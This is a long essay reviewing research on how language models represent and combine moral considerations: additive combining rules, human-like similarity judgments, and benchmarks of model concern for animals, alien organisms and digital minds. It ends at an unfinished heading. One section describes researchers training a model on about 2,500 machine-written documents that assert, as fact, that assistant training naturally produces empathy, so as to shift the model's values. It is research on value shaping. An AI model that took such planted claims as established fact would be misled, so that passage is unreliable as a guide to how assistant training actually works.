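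When a soldier is ordered to inform on a friend, people see a conflict between loyalty and authority. A readout built on a model's directions for these two values might barely distinguish the two sides if those directions are similar. In Reblitz-Richardson's models, loyalty and authority had the most similar directions of any pair in the middle and last layers for which the study reports every pair.

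When Reblitz-Richardson grouped a model's activations for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the moral foundations. The best match scored 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A probe can find the foundations, but the model may not use them as units. Narrower features, such as those Yu and colleagues found for physical suffering and, separately, emotional distress, might be better candidates for the factors in a combining rule.

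Yu and colleagues steered models along one moral foundation at a time, so their experiments don't show what happens when two change together. Researchers could test this by steering toward care alone, authority alone, and both at once. If the effects add, the shift from steering toward both will equal the sum of the other two shifts. If it doesn't, the difference measures an interaction, though researchers would have to rule out that the stronger combined steering had disrupted the model.

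Evaluations of written answers also do not establish which rule models use to combine moral considerations. Models scored low on MoReBench's criteria for weighing considerations, possibly because they gave the considerations the wrong weights, combined them badly, or combined them well but explained it poorly.

### Predicting combinations that were held out

A better test would fit a combining rule to some combinations and use it to predict the others. With six foundations, researchers could fit the rule to ten of the 15 kinds of dilemma and hold out five, making sure that every foundation appears among the ten, then repeat this with different sets held out.

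Suppose they hold out conflicts between care and authority. If representations are additive, the missing direction should be

*d*(care, authority) = *d*(care, loyalty) + *d*(fairness, authority) − *d*(fairness, loyalty)

For this purpose, each *d* should be the average activation for a kind of dilemma minus the average for its neutral sentences, without rescaling to length 1. Loyalty and fairness cancel out of the prediction. Anything common to all dilemmas, such as narrative style, is added twice and subtracted once, so it correctly stays in the prediction. This avoids comparing stories with plain statements.

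The researchers would compare the prediction with the actual direction, and check whether it comes closer than two simpler guesses, the average of all the training dilemmas and the most similar training combination. To find out how good a prediction could be, they would compute the held-out direction twice, from separate halves of the care–authority dilemmas. If the halves have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, a prediction that reaches 0.45 is nearly as good as possible.

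An additive rule predicts a model's verdict on one pair of moral considerations from its verdicts on other pairs. Suppose each dilemma asks whether to serve one consideration at the expense of another, and the model's log-odds of answering yes are 2 for care over loyalty, 1 for fairness over authority and 0.5 for fairness over loyalty. The rule then predicts log-odds of 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 for care over authority. If the model's actual log-odds are −1, care and authority interact, or the rule is wrong in some other way. People should judge the same dilemmas for comparison, because their verdicts may depart from the sum in the same direction.

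Since additivity isn't the ideal, the test should also include interactions that a model could learn from one setting and apply in another. Duress is a good example because it cancels the force of a promise, and also of consent or a signed will. For any factor and modifier, the interaction is

*I* = *m*(both) − *m*(factor only) − *m*(modifier only) + *m*(neither)

where *m* is the log-odds of the verdict. If a free promise raises the log-odds that someone ought to act by 4, duress alone does nothing and a coerced promise does nothing, then *I* = 0 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −4. Researchers would fit a readout on promises and wills, with and without duress, and test it on consent. A purely additive readout would always give *I* = 0. One that had memorized "coerced promise" and "coerced will" might also fail on consent, while one that had captured what duress does should succeed.

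Even when a combination such as coerced consent is held out of the readout's training, the language model has probably read about it many times. The test could instead use an invented modifier, such as a society's custom that ringing a bell during a promise cancels it. A few examples with promises and debts would establish the custom, and the test would then ask about an oath. Single-factor and combined cases should have the same style, length and emotional tone, and some should mention both considerations without conflict.

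If the representation follows the rule but the verdicts don't, the model may combine the factors internally but hardly use the result when it answers. If only the verdicts follow the rule, the model may combine the factors in a form that the directions don't capture. To help show whether the model uses the predicted direction, researchers could add it to the activations for a neutral case and compare its effect with that of an equally long direction for another combination.

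If a model passes the test, its judgments about new combinations of the tested factors deserve some trust. Suppose a simulated mind agrees to its own deletion after the operator threatens to torment its copies. A model that handles duress consistently has a good chance of recognizing that this consent doesn't count. But if the mind agrees freely and has a backup from last week, the model also needs to know whether the backup cancels the wrong of ending a life, reduces it or makes no difference. Hardly any human cases differ in whether the person has something like a backup.

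## Human similarity judgments as evidence about new cases

Someone with no rule about deleting a backed-up mind can still compare it to acts it partly resembles, such as causing amnesia, burning a diary and killing. People often judge new cases this way, as they might with Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears. If a learner does the same, its similarity judgments determine how its values extend to new cases.

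Suppose people and a model both rate hurting a dog at −1 and deleting a file at 0. An operator then wants to shut down a simulation that may be able to suffer. A simple way to rate the shutdown is to average the known ratings, weighted by how similar each known case is to the new one:

rating(new) = *s*(dog) × (−1) + *s*(file) × 0

People find the shutdown more like hurting a dog and give the two cases weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The model's weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The rule then gives −0.7 for people and −0.1 for the model, although they agree about every known case. Collecting more ratings of dogs and files wouldn't reveal the difference.

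A language model doesn't explicitly follow this rule, but the simplest probes nearly do. The score from a difference-of-means direction equals

(average of *h*ᵢ · *h*(*x*) over the harmful cases) − (average of *h*ᵢ · *h*(*x*) over the harmless cases)

A dot product is one measure of similarity, so the probe effectively checks whether the new case is more similar to the harmful training cases or to the harmless ones.

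### Comparing two senses of similarity

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a model and people, treat the same items as similar. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the relations between items, because a person's mental representations and a model's activations have no common coordinates that researchers could compare directly. Researchers list the similarity of every pair of items for people and for the model, then correlate the two lists, often by rank.

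| Pair | People | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurting a dog, shutting down the simulation | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Deleting a file, shutting down the simulation | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Hurting a dog, deleting a file | 0 | 0 |

The same pair is least similar in both lists, but the other two pairs are in reverse order, so the rank correlation is 0.5 (identical order would give 1).

People find the odd-one-out task easier than rating similarity numerically. They see three items and pick the one least like the other two. For a model, researchers compute the similarity of each pair and treat the item outside the closest pair as the model's choice. In this example, people would pick the file, and the model's choice would be the dog. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches people's. Random guessing would give an accuracy of one third.

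A model can agree with people about single items without sharing their sense of which items are similar. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of individual sentences matched people's fairly well. The match was much weaker under representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the patterns of similarity among sentences. By this measure, models also matched people less well than one group of people matched another.

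### Early evidence that human-like similarity helps

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, examined whether representational alignment helps a model learn a new category from a few examples. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object only by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat than a chair?" If the learner's sense of similarity disagrees with the teacher's on a share ε of such questions, each answer carries

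1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits of information

With 10% disagreement, the learner needs about two answers to get one bit of information. With 30% it needs more than eight, and with 50% the answers are useless. Above 50% they become useful again, because a learner that is reliably wrong can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning, with the worst learning at medium alignment.

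Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people and found the U-shaped relationship their theory predicted. Models with high or low alignment to human judgments learned better from a few examples than models in between. On photographs that fool most image classifiers, the five most aligned models, by one measure of alignment, were right 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the five closest to average alignment and 31% for the five least aligned. The good few-shot results at low alignment may partly reflect a few good model designs rather than the theory, since all the models of one design, BEiT, combined very low alignment with good few-shot learning.

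The link also weakened as the test images became less like those used to measure alignment. It was strongest for photographs of everyday objects, weaker for grayscale pictures of clothes, and weakest for handwritten digits.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, extended the idea to values. They used 50 short descriptions of actions from the justice part of the ETHICS dataset, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride, or demanding a live chicken from a customer who liked her manicure. One group of 200 people rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of actions. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on morality, fairness, honesty or one of seven other qualities.

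The learner was a simple program that predicted ratings from a fixed table of similarities. In the version that Wynn and colleagues analyze mathematically, the prediction for new actions is

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*

Here *y* holds the known ratings, *K* holds the similarities among the known actions, and *K*\* holds the similarities between the known actions and the new ones. Multiplying by *K*⁻¹ keeps near-duplicates among the known actions from counting twice. If the known actions have nothing in common, as with the dog and the file, the formula reduces to the weighted sum in the example.

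In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose among ten of 25 actions and received a noisy version of people's rating of its choice. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Wynn and colleagues repeated this with similarity tables from 20 language models. The more a model's table resembled people's, the better the program did on the new actions, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality. The correlation was 0.77 when they measured alignment only on pairs of a known and a new action (*K*\*), and 0.50 when they used only pairs of known actions (*K*). The mathematics predicts this order, since errors in *K*\* reduce performance more than equal errors in *K*.

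More human-like similarity helped with nine of the ten qualities. The exception was difficulty, which may depend too much on who performs the action. As a control, the researchers used a table based only on the length of each description. On new actions, the program made 438 bad choices in 1,000 rounds with that table and 18 with people's similarity ratings. Gradually shifting each language model's table toward the human one also improved results, which is better evidence of causation than a correlation across models that differ in many ways.

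The new actions came from the same pool as the known ones, so the test covered held-out cases rather than unprecedented ones. Alignment also mattered much less for chat models that simply read the past choices and ratings. Across nine of these models, the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1, mainly because nearly all of them already avoided immoral actions.

### Training models on human similarity

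If human-like similarity helps, developers can try to train models to have it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this for images in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They adjusted one vision model to fit 4.7 million choices in which 12,340 people had picked the odd one out of three pictures, drawn from a set of 1,854 objects. They then used that model to label ten million new sets of three and trained other models on the labels.

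When two of the three images came from the same category, several of the original models matched people about as well as people matched each other, but when the images came from three broadly different categories, the models matched people's majority choice only 36 to 57% of the time. One model placed lizards close to plants and fruit, apparently because of their texture, color or background. Training raised accuracy on comparisons across broad categories to 66–69%. It also improved classification from a single example in 32 of 40 tests and made the models more robust to distribution shifts.

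This matters for moral cases because comparing a simulated mind with a dog or a file means comparing very different kinds of things. Models may learn some human-like similarity judgments without special training, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that very different vision networks learn a shared set of dimensions, and that these dimensions best match human brain activity. But the lizard case suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the broad groupings.

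Language models can fail to distinguish cases that are worded similarly but differ morally. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small edits to 30 moral scenarios. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and −0.32 to someone who always pays them off before buying food for their children. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, gave ratings of 3.7 and 3.81.

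*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng et al., 2026) is the closest moral counterpart to the work on images. It uses 251,334 judgments of everyday actions. Each judgment includes a moral foundation, a rating from −2 to 2, and the annotator's estimate of how many people would agree. Li, Teng and colleagues converted each judgment into ten numbers, one for the virtue and one for the vice in each of five foundations. For example, one annotator rated doing something that makes people lose trust in you at −1, with an agreement score of 3 out of 4, which gives ½ × ¾ = 0.375 for betrayal and 0 for the other nine numbers.

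Human and model similarity hardly matched. In the four models that Li and colleagues went on to train, the RSA correlation was only about 0.05 to 0.06. In 18 of 23 models, the average activations for typical acts of care and typical acts of harm pointed partly in the same direction. Yu and colleagues had described the alignment between models and human moral perceptions as robust, but they used an easier test, which checked only whether a model can tell that a text is about care or harm at all. A model can pass that test even if it represents helping and hurting as similar.

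Li and colleagues then trained the four models in two ways on the same judgments. Training them to give the right answers raised their accuracy on moral questions to about 69–78% but left RSA almost unchanged. Training their internal similarities to match the human ones raised RSA to 0.24–0.28 but had little effect on accuracy. Training on similarity also made the models harder to trick into harmful behavior, while training on answers made them easier to trick.

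This is promising for harmful requests in unfamiliar wording, but the gain may not come entirely from human similarity judgments. When Li and colleagues shuffled the ratings among actions within each foundation, training on similarity still produced part of the improvement, and in one model the shuffled version did better on some tests. The gain may also come partly from a term meant to preserve the model's general behavior, which was included in the training on similarity but not in the training on answers.

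A bigger problem for unprecedented cases is that Li and colleagues computed similarity from the moral ratings instead of asking people how similar two actions were. Any two actions rated 0.375 for betrayal therefore count as identical, and someone would have to rate how wrong it is to shut down a simulation before that action could be compared with others. The similarity ratings that Wynn and colleagues collected don't have this problem, because people can compare two actions before deciding how wrong either one is.

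### Whether concepts must come before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that an AI system needs to share people's concepts before anyone can align its values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks pouring juice into a taller, thinner glass makes more of it. An adult and the child may both want to share the juice equally and still disagree about what is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume. Similarly, an AI could share people's view that suffering is bad and still see nothing wrong with the shutdown, if it had no concept of suffering that applied to software.

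A formal version of the argument appears in Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't realize that the building is open, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows all the routes will conclude that she prefers fast food. The remedy is to infer her preferences *R* and her picture of the situation *C* together:

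P(*R*, *C* | path) ∝ P(path | *R*, *C*) × P(*R*, *C*)

In simulated mazes, a program that inferred only preferences gave the wrong answer with high confidence in the case like Alice's, while a program that inferred both got it right. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% got this case right and 98 or 99% got the easier cases right. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the program that inferred both and at 0.76 with the preference-only program. These correlations come from only four scenarios, so the contrast in the hard case is stronger evidence.

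An AI could easily make the same mistake about simulated minds. If an operator shuts down simulations every day, the AI might infer that the operator doesn't care whether they suffer, when the operator just doesn't believe they can.

However, the experiment doesn't show that concepts must come first. The successful program inferred both at once, and used what Alice seemed to want as evidence about what she knew. Her mistake was about whether a door was open, not about what a concept covers. Shared concepts aren't enough either. In Carlsmith's example, two people can have the same concepts of pain, pig and community and still disagree about experiments on pigs. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that even a close match between representations doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts as people do. Their argument does support the weaker claim that an AI with badly mistaken concepts will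 probably misread people's values and misapply them.

### Purpose, distance, disagreement and prejudice

Similarity depends on what the comparison is for. The simulation is like a file to a technician who needs disk space, but like a dog to someone worried about suffering. If the simulation shares only the capacity to suffer with the dog and only its existence as software with the file, weighting these features 0.7 and 0.3 produces exactly the human similarities in the example. Those similarities may therefore reflect a view about what matters morally rather than provide independent evidence for it.

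Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by stating the purpose of the comparison, for example by asking which actions are most alike in what they do to the subject. But the more precisely they specify which respect matters, the more of the moral question they have already answered. The survey by Wynn and colleagues asked only how similar two actions were, without mentioning morality, and the ratings were still useful for nine of the ten qualities. This result is encouraging for ordinary actions, but less so for the shutdown, which resembles different actions in different respects.

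High alignment on familiar items is also weak evidence of alignment on distant ones. Suppose a model's similarities match people's perfectly on all 1,225 pairs of 50 ordinary actions. Adding the shutdown creates 50 new pairs. If the model's similarities for those pairs cover the usual range but are unrelated to people's, the overall correlation is still about 0.96. Researchers should therefore report the pairs that include the new case separately, as Wynn and colleagues did for their unseen actions. People's judgments of those pairs may be noisy, though. In the image study, people agreed with each other 89% of the time when two of the three images came from the same category, but only 62% when all three came from broadly different categories.

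Averages can also hide disagreement. If 70% of people think the shutdown is just like hurting a dog and 30% think it is just like deleting a file, the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the rule gives −0.7, a rating that nobody in the group holds. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that their theory works equally well for one person, but few people would complete enough comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues partly avoid the problem by training models on estimated probabilities for each choice instead of a single right answer. After this training, the models were more uncertain about triplets that took people longer to judge. That link had been weak or absent for distant comparisons. A moral version of this training could preserve the 70/30 split.

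Finally, people's sense of similarity may be prejudiced. People may find a being with a human face more like themselves than one that resembles a spider, even if both have the same thoughts and feelings. A model trained to share that sense of similarity would give the spider-like being less weight. A bias against some animals could also carry over to any new being that resembles them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that representational alignment may reproduce or amplify social biases, and Muttenthaler and colleagues say that perfect alignment with human judgment may not be desirable.

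Researchers could measure how prejudice about appearance affects similarity judgments by describing two beings with the same mental life but different bodies and asking people which familiar cases each one resembles. If the answers change with the body, researchers could train the model on judgments with that effect removed. But this correction assumes that appearance doesn't matter morally, which the similarity judgments themselves can't establish.

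## Concern for animals, aliens and digital minds in model answers

Whether a spider-like body should count against a being depends on what makes something a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Scratching a car wrongs its owner, if anyone, while kicking a stray dog wrongs the dog. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. The main proposals are:

- Sentience: the being can have experiences that feel good or bad.
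- Agency: it has goals of its own and acts on them or, on stricter versions, can act for reasons.
- Relationships: it has a morally important tie to others, for example as a relative, a member of a community, or a creature that depends on whoever bred or built it.

Typical adult humans meet all three conditions, so ordinary cases don't reveal which one matters. Other beings meet only some of them:

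| Being | Sentience | Agency | Relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newborn baby | Yes | Hardly any | Strong |
| Farmed pig | Yes | Some | Depends on the people who bred it |
| Wild boar | Yes | Some | Few ties to people |
| Simulated mind with plans but no feelings | No | Yes | Depends on who knows it |

Suppose a simulated mind has agency but feels nothing. Someone who thinks only sentience counts will say that deleting it doesn't wrong it, and someone who thinks agency is enough can disagree without either being mistaken about the facts. So when a model's verdict on a pig or a digital mind looks odd, the model may be using a different criterion for moral status rather than misapplying a shared one. Some answers, such as denying that pigs feel pain, are errors whichever criterion is used.

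### Animals in surveys and dilemmas

Speciesism is discrimination on the basis of species. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) collected 1,003 statements they considered speciesist, such as praise for a soft new pigskin jacket, and gave them to 17 language models. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong.

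Neither figure measures how well the models extend a concept. Every statement in the set was speciesist by the researchers' definition, so a model that labelled everything speciesist would have scored 100%. The 34% isn't an accuracy score either, because the models' answers mostly matched current opinion in the Western societies the test covers, where most people accept meat and leather.

The breakdown of the 34% is more informative. The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% of those about hunting, 30% of those about leather and 28% of those about meat. These differences follow Western custom rather than sentience or agency, since an animal killed for its fur has no more of either than one killed for meat.

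Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had used with people. In a dilemma with two sinking boats, the models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. But when a human and a chimpanzee needed the same medicine and the text described them as equally intelligent, all seven models were neutral, while people favored the human. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five of the seven models favored it.

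The models may base their answers on cognitive capacity, which is closer to agency than to species or sentience, and assume that humans have more of it. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest this only tentatively. The dilemmas emphasized intelligence, and a model might give weight to anything a question emphasizes. A version that emphasized something irrelevant, such as fur color, would help test this. The surveys were probably also in the models' training data.

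Newer models still rank animals by their place in human life. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (2026), Luong, Chen and colleagues asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for a view about an animal's welfare and then argued against it for three turns. The models held their views most firmly for companion animals, less firmly for wild animals, and least firmly for farmed animals and invertebrates. An AI judge scored the answers, but its scores for those three turns correlated at only 0.47 with those of human experts, who also agreed poorly with one another.

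### A driving test with a price on sparing animals

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when sparing an animal uses extra fuel. Nine models each drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model chose to drive over the animal without penalty, swerve (usually using 2 units of fuel) or take a much longer way round. Hitting a rock used 10 units and damaged the tractor. The models hit at most 1% of the rocks they met, so they understood the controls.

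In the main version, the instructions listed the driver's morality among three things that counted toward the score, without defining it or mentioning animals. The table shows how often some of the models drove over what was in front of them:

| Model | Animals, morality mentioned | Hay bales, morality mentioned | Animals, morality not mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
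| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

The hay bales are a useful control. Haiku flattened nearly all of them and spared nearly all the animals, so it was treating animals differently from objects. Sol avoided both the animals and the bales, and in its messages to the other driver it mentioned avoiding damage to the bales. Its low rate of hitting animals may therefore reflect general caution about breaking things.

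Most of the models extended the undefined word "moral" to animals without help, but not to theft. All nine took corn from the neighbor's field, and mentioning morality made no significant difference to how much they took. This may be because the game paused for a decision about each animal but included the neighbor's field in a list of possible destinations.

The rates also depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. When Brazilek and colleagues removed four lines about how the tractor moves, which didn't mention animals, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 18% to about 3% and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. A single rate is therefore weak evidence of how much a model cares about animals in general.

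All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. They also hit boars more often than pigs, although the two are about equally sentient. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were protecting the farm's property, but note that some of the wild animals could count as pests. In the conversations that Luong and colleagues studied, wild animals did better than farmed ones. The models don't seem to apply one fixed ranking of animals everywhere.

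### Alien organisms and digital minds

Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty, or MORU, is a test with less familiar subjects. Inspect Evals' *MORU*, the test's page in a public collection of AI tests, lists 67 scenarios, each in English, Malay and Hindi. In 34, the model advises a researcher who has found organisms in the ocean beneath the surface of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. In one of these, the chief geologist wants to drill faster before the weather changes, but faster drilling would probably kill any organisms near the site. Another 16 scenarios concern digital minds. For example, an operator might need to shut down thousands of "basic virtual agents" to free up resources for an urgent upgrade, which is close to the case of deleting a simulated mind. The rest are about vulnerable people and an AI's own values.

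Other language models grade the answers. They give a pass or fail on up to 16 dimensions, depending on the scenario. These are some of the scores from February 2026:

| Dimension | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 0.842 | 0.816 | 0.740 | 0.713 | 0.711 |
| Offers less harmful options | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.934 |
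| Gives practical advice | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.857 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Considers the entities' interests | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.796 | 0.844 | 0.778 |
| Acknowledges evidence of sentience | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| Takes precautions with novel entities | 0.587 | 0.538 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.361 |

All five models are now well behind current models. The overall score is also a poor measure of how they treat unfamiliar beings, because it includes general virtues such as giving practical advice. Even the best model passed less than 60% of the time on precaution toward novel entities, the dimension closest to this subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also one of the two graders, so it helped grade its own answers.

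### What the rubrics reward

A low score for precaution indicates a failure only if precaution is the right response. The rubric contrasts taking precautions with assuming that the entities have no moral status, but a model could instead estimate a 1% chance that the organisms feel anything, weigh that against the value of the samples, and recommend drilling. Many thoughtful people would defend that answer, but a grader following the rubric might well fail it.

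A related test, ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), has a similar problem. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, which introduced the test under an earlier name, gives the example of a model that must choose between saving a farmed pig and a wild boar. Claude Haiku chose the boar, reasoning that its loss would leave a gap in an ecosystem, while farmers can breed more pigs. The grader marked this wrong on avoiding prejudice because the rubric counts wildness as a superficial property. A reader objected that one could disagree with Haiku without finding it prejudiced, and that species often correlates with properties that do matter, as with an octopus and a shrimp. One of the test's makers replied that Haiku's reasons had nothing to do with the animals' ability to suffer.

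That reply assumes that the capacity to suffer is what counts, a respectable view but one rejected by people who give weight to ecosystems or relationships. Other parts of the rubric are much less controversial, such as the requirement to treat harming many animals as worse than harming a few. The score averages the two kinds of requirement together, so a model could lose points either for overlooking an animal's pain or for having a different theory of what matters. Sentient Futures acknowledges that the scoring also penalizes short answers.

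ANIMA includes control questions to check that a model doesn't extend concern to everything. These questions concern things that superficially resemble sentient beings but that nobody regards as sentient, like the unfeeling doll in the earlier example. Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* reports that four models scored between 0.971 and 1 on these questions, so they avoid the crudest kind of overextension. But because nearly every model passes, the control questions can't show which models extend concern appropriately in harder cases.

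None of the 16 dimensions listed for MORU is a control. A model that urged as much caution for a simple script as for a simulated person would lose no points on precaution, and the "basic virtual agents" in the scenario might be simple scripts. A better test would compare a model's answers to two versions of a scenario. In one version, the Europan organisms learn to avoid whatever damages them and give up food to do so, while in the other, a mineral film that drifts with the current replaces them. A model should recommend more caution in the first version, however cautious it is overall, so graders could accept different views about how much caution is enough.

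### Training on documents about animals

Researchers have also tried to change how much concern models show. One method is midtraining, in which developers train a model on more documents after its initial training but before its training as an assistant. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used further training on documents to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more compassionate toward animals, although for their main comparison they started with a version that was already an assistant.

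The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,500 reports and policy papers. Many claimed that training an AI to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant naturally leads it to empathize with nonhuman beings. The documents presented concern for welfare as something competent institutions have, but never told the reader to care about animals. They trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

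On the original 26 questions of ANIMA, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on questions and answers 40.4%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then gave both models ordinary instruction training, which had nothing to do with animals:

| Examples of ordinary training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
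| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples, partly because the other model's score rose by 11 points, although the additional examples weren't about animals. In a separate test, ordinary training raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17 and 20%. ANIMA scores therefore partly reflect how well a model answers questions.

One model was trained on documents containing 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million, so the initial gap of 36 points doesn't show that documents are a better way to teach compassion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they used a single small model and hadn't checked the AI judge against human experts.

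The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had also written the documents. Training on Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for documents by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for documents by Grok 4 Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini wrote better training data. But a model trained on Gemini's documents may also pick up its phrasing, and a Gemini judge could score that phrasing higher. Judging the same answers with several unrelated models would help to separate these explanations.

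### Transfer to humans and invented beings

Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the model trained on animal documents, which never mentioned humans, with one trained on documents about urban density that they produced in the same way. The first model scored higher on 15 questions, mostly about compassion toward people and about seeking power. The difference was statistically significant both before and after ordinary training (p = 0.007 and 0.009). The comparison rules out the possibility that any synthetic policy documents would have had the same effect.

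There is less evidence about aliens and digital minds. *News*, from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's organization Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), describes early tests that included questions about Pardimulons, a species the researchers made up. The original model identified the Pardimulons as the main sufferers in 9 of 20 answers and the trained model did so in 19 of 20, a large difference for such a small test. The number of answers that considered the wellbeing of digital minds rose from 5 in 50 to 9 in 50. CaML calls this excellent evidence of generalization, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

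In Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, CaML also reports that models rank in nearly the same order on MORU as on the animal test, and infers that compassion is one general value that a model can have more or less of. The tables from Inspect Evals give this little support. Four models appear in both tables, and GPT-5 mini scores highest in each, but the order of the other three is reversed. Those three have similar scores, and the tables list different versions of Grok, so the reversal doesn't refute the claim either. Even a perfect match could arise because some models write longer and more careful answers about everything.

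### How later training changes the scores

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the kind of later training matters. They took a Llama model that had learned from the animal documents and trained it further on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or programming. On the English questions in ANIMA, the score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after helpfulness training. After programming training it was 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score. In a second experiment, with reinforcement learning and another helpfulness dataset, the score was also higher after programming training (30.3%) than after helpfulness training (15.4%).

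Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training erodes concern for animals and that training on programming preserves it. But helpfulness training also lowered the score by 33 points on the control questions, which test whether a model withholds concern from things that feel nothing. If the model had only stopped caring about animals, that score should not have fallen. The training seems to have made the answers worse more generally, though there were few control questions.

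The MORU results are consistent with this. On the English scenarios, the score rose from 58.0% to 71.9% after programming and fell to 46.4% after helpfulness training. The programming exercises may have taught the model to write thorough, well-organized answers, but they are unlikely to have taught it about aliens. The helpfulness data, which consisted largely of short answers by human writers, may have taught it to be brief. With the Malay and Hindi versions included, the two models scored nearly the same, at 51.2% and 52.3%.

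As a control, a Llama model that had never seen the animal documents should go through the same two kinds of training. If its scores moved just as far, the change would have little to do with compassion, but a much smaller shift would make the original conclusion more convincing.

### Whether there is one concept of compassion

Training on documents about animals probably did change how the model answers questions about humans. There are at least three possible reasons:

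- The training strengthened a general concept of compassion, which the model applies to anything that can suffer.
- The model learned that AI assistants like itself talk about welfare, so it does this whoever is affected.
- It learned phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings", which earn points on almost any subject.

Another experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh gives some support to the second explanation. They trained one model on documents that linked concern for animals to AI assistants, and another on documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. The first model scored noticeably higher on ANIMA, which suggests that part of the effect comes from the model's picture of what an AI assistant is like. A general concept of compassion could still account for the rest.

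Better questions would help, but only partly. If the model also recommended caution about the drifting mineral film, that would favor the explanations based on habits of speech. If it became better at distinguishing the film from the organisms, it would be applying the concept more accurately as well as more strongly. This distinction also matters for steering vectors. But a model with separate concepts of human, animal and digital welfare could apply all of them well and give much the same answers as a model with one general concept.

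Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell these apart. They could find a direction for harm using only animal cases, remove it, and see whether the model's concern for humans and digital minds also falls. They would also need to check that the model still answers other questions normally. CaML reports that its documents moved a larger Llama model along a direction for compassion, but this doesn't show that the model uses the same direction for every kind of subject. A shared direction also wouldn't settle whether the concept extends correctly, since the concept could cover humans, pigs and Pardimulons but leave out the simulated mind.

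## Representations of pain and mind across kinds of subject

How a model handles new cases depends partly on whether it has one representation of welfare or several. A general representation of suffering could apply to a simulated mind the first time the model reads about one, but separate representations for people and farm animals might not.

The studies that come closest to testing this looked for directions for pain, pleasure or consciousness. Several of them are about the model's own supposed pain, so their results provide less evidence about concern for others than they might seem to.

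### A direction for pain

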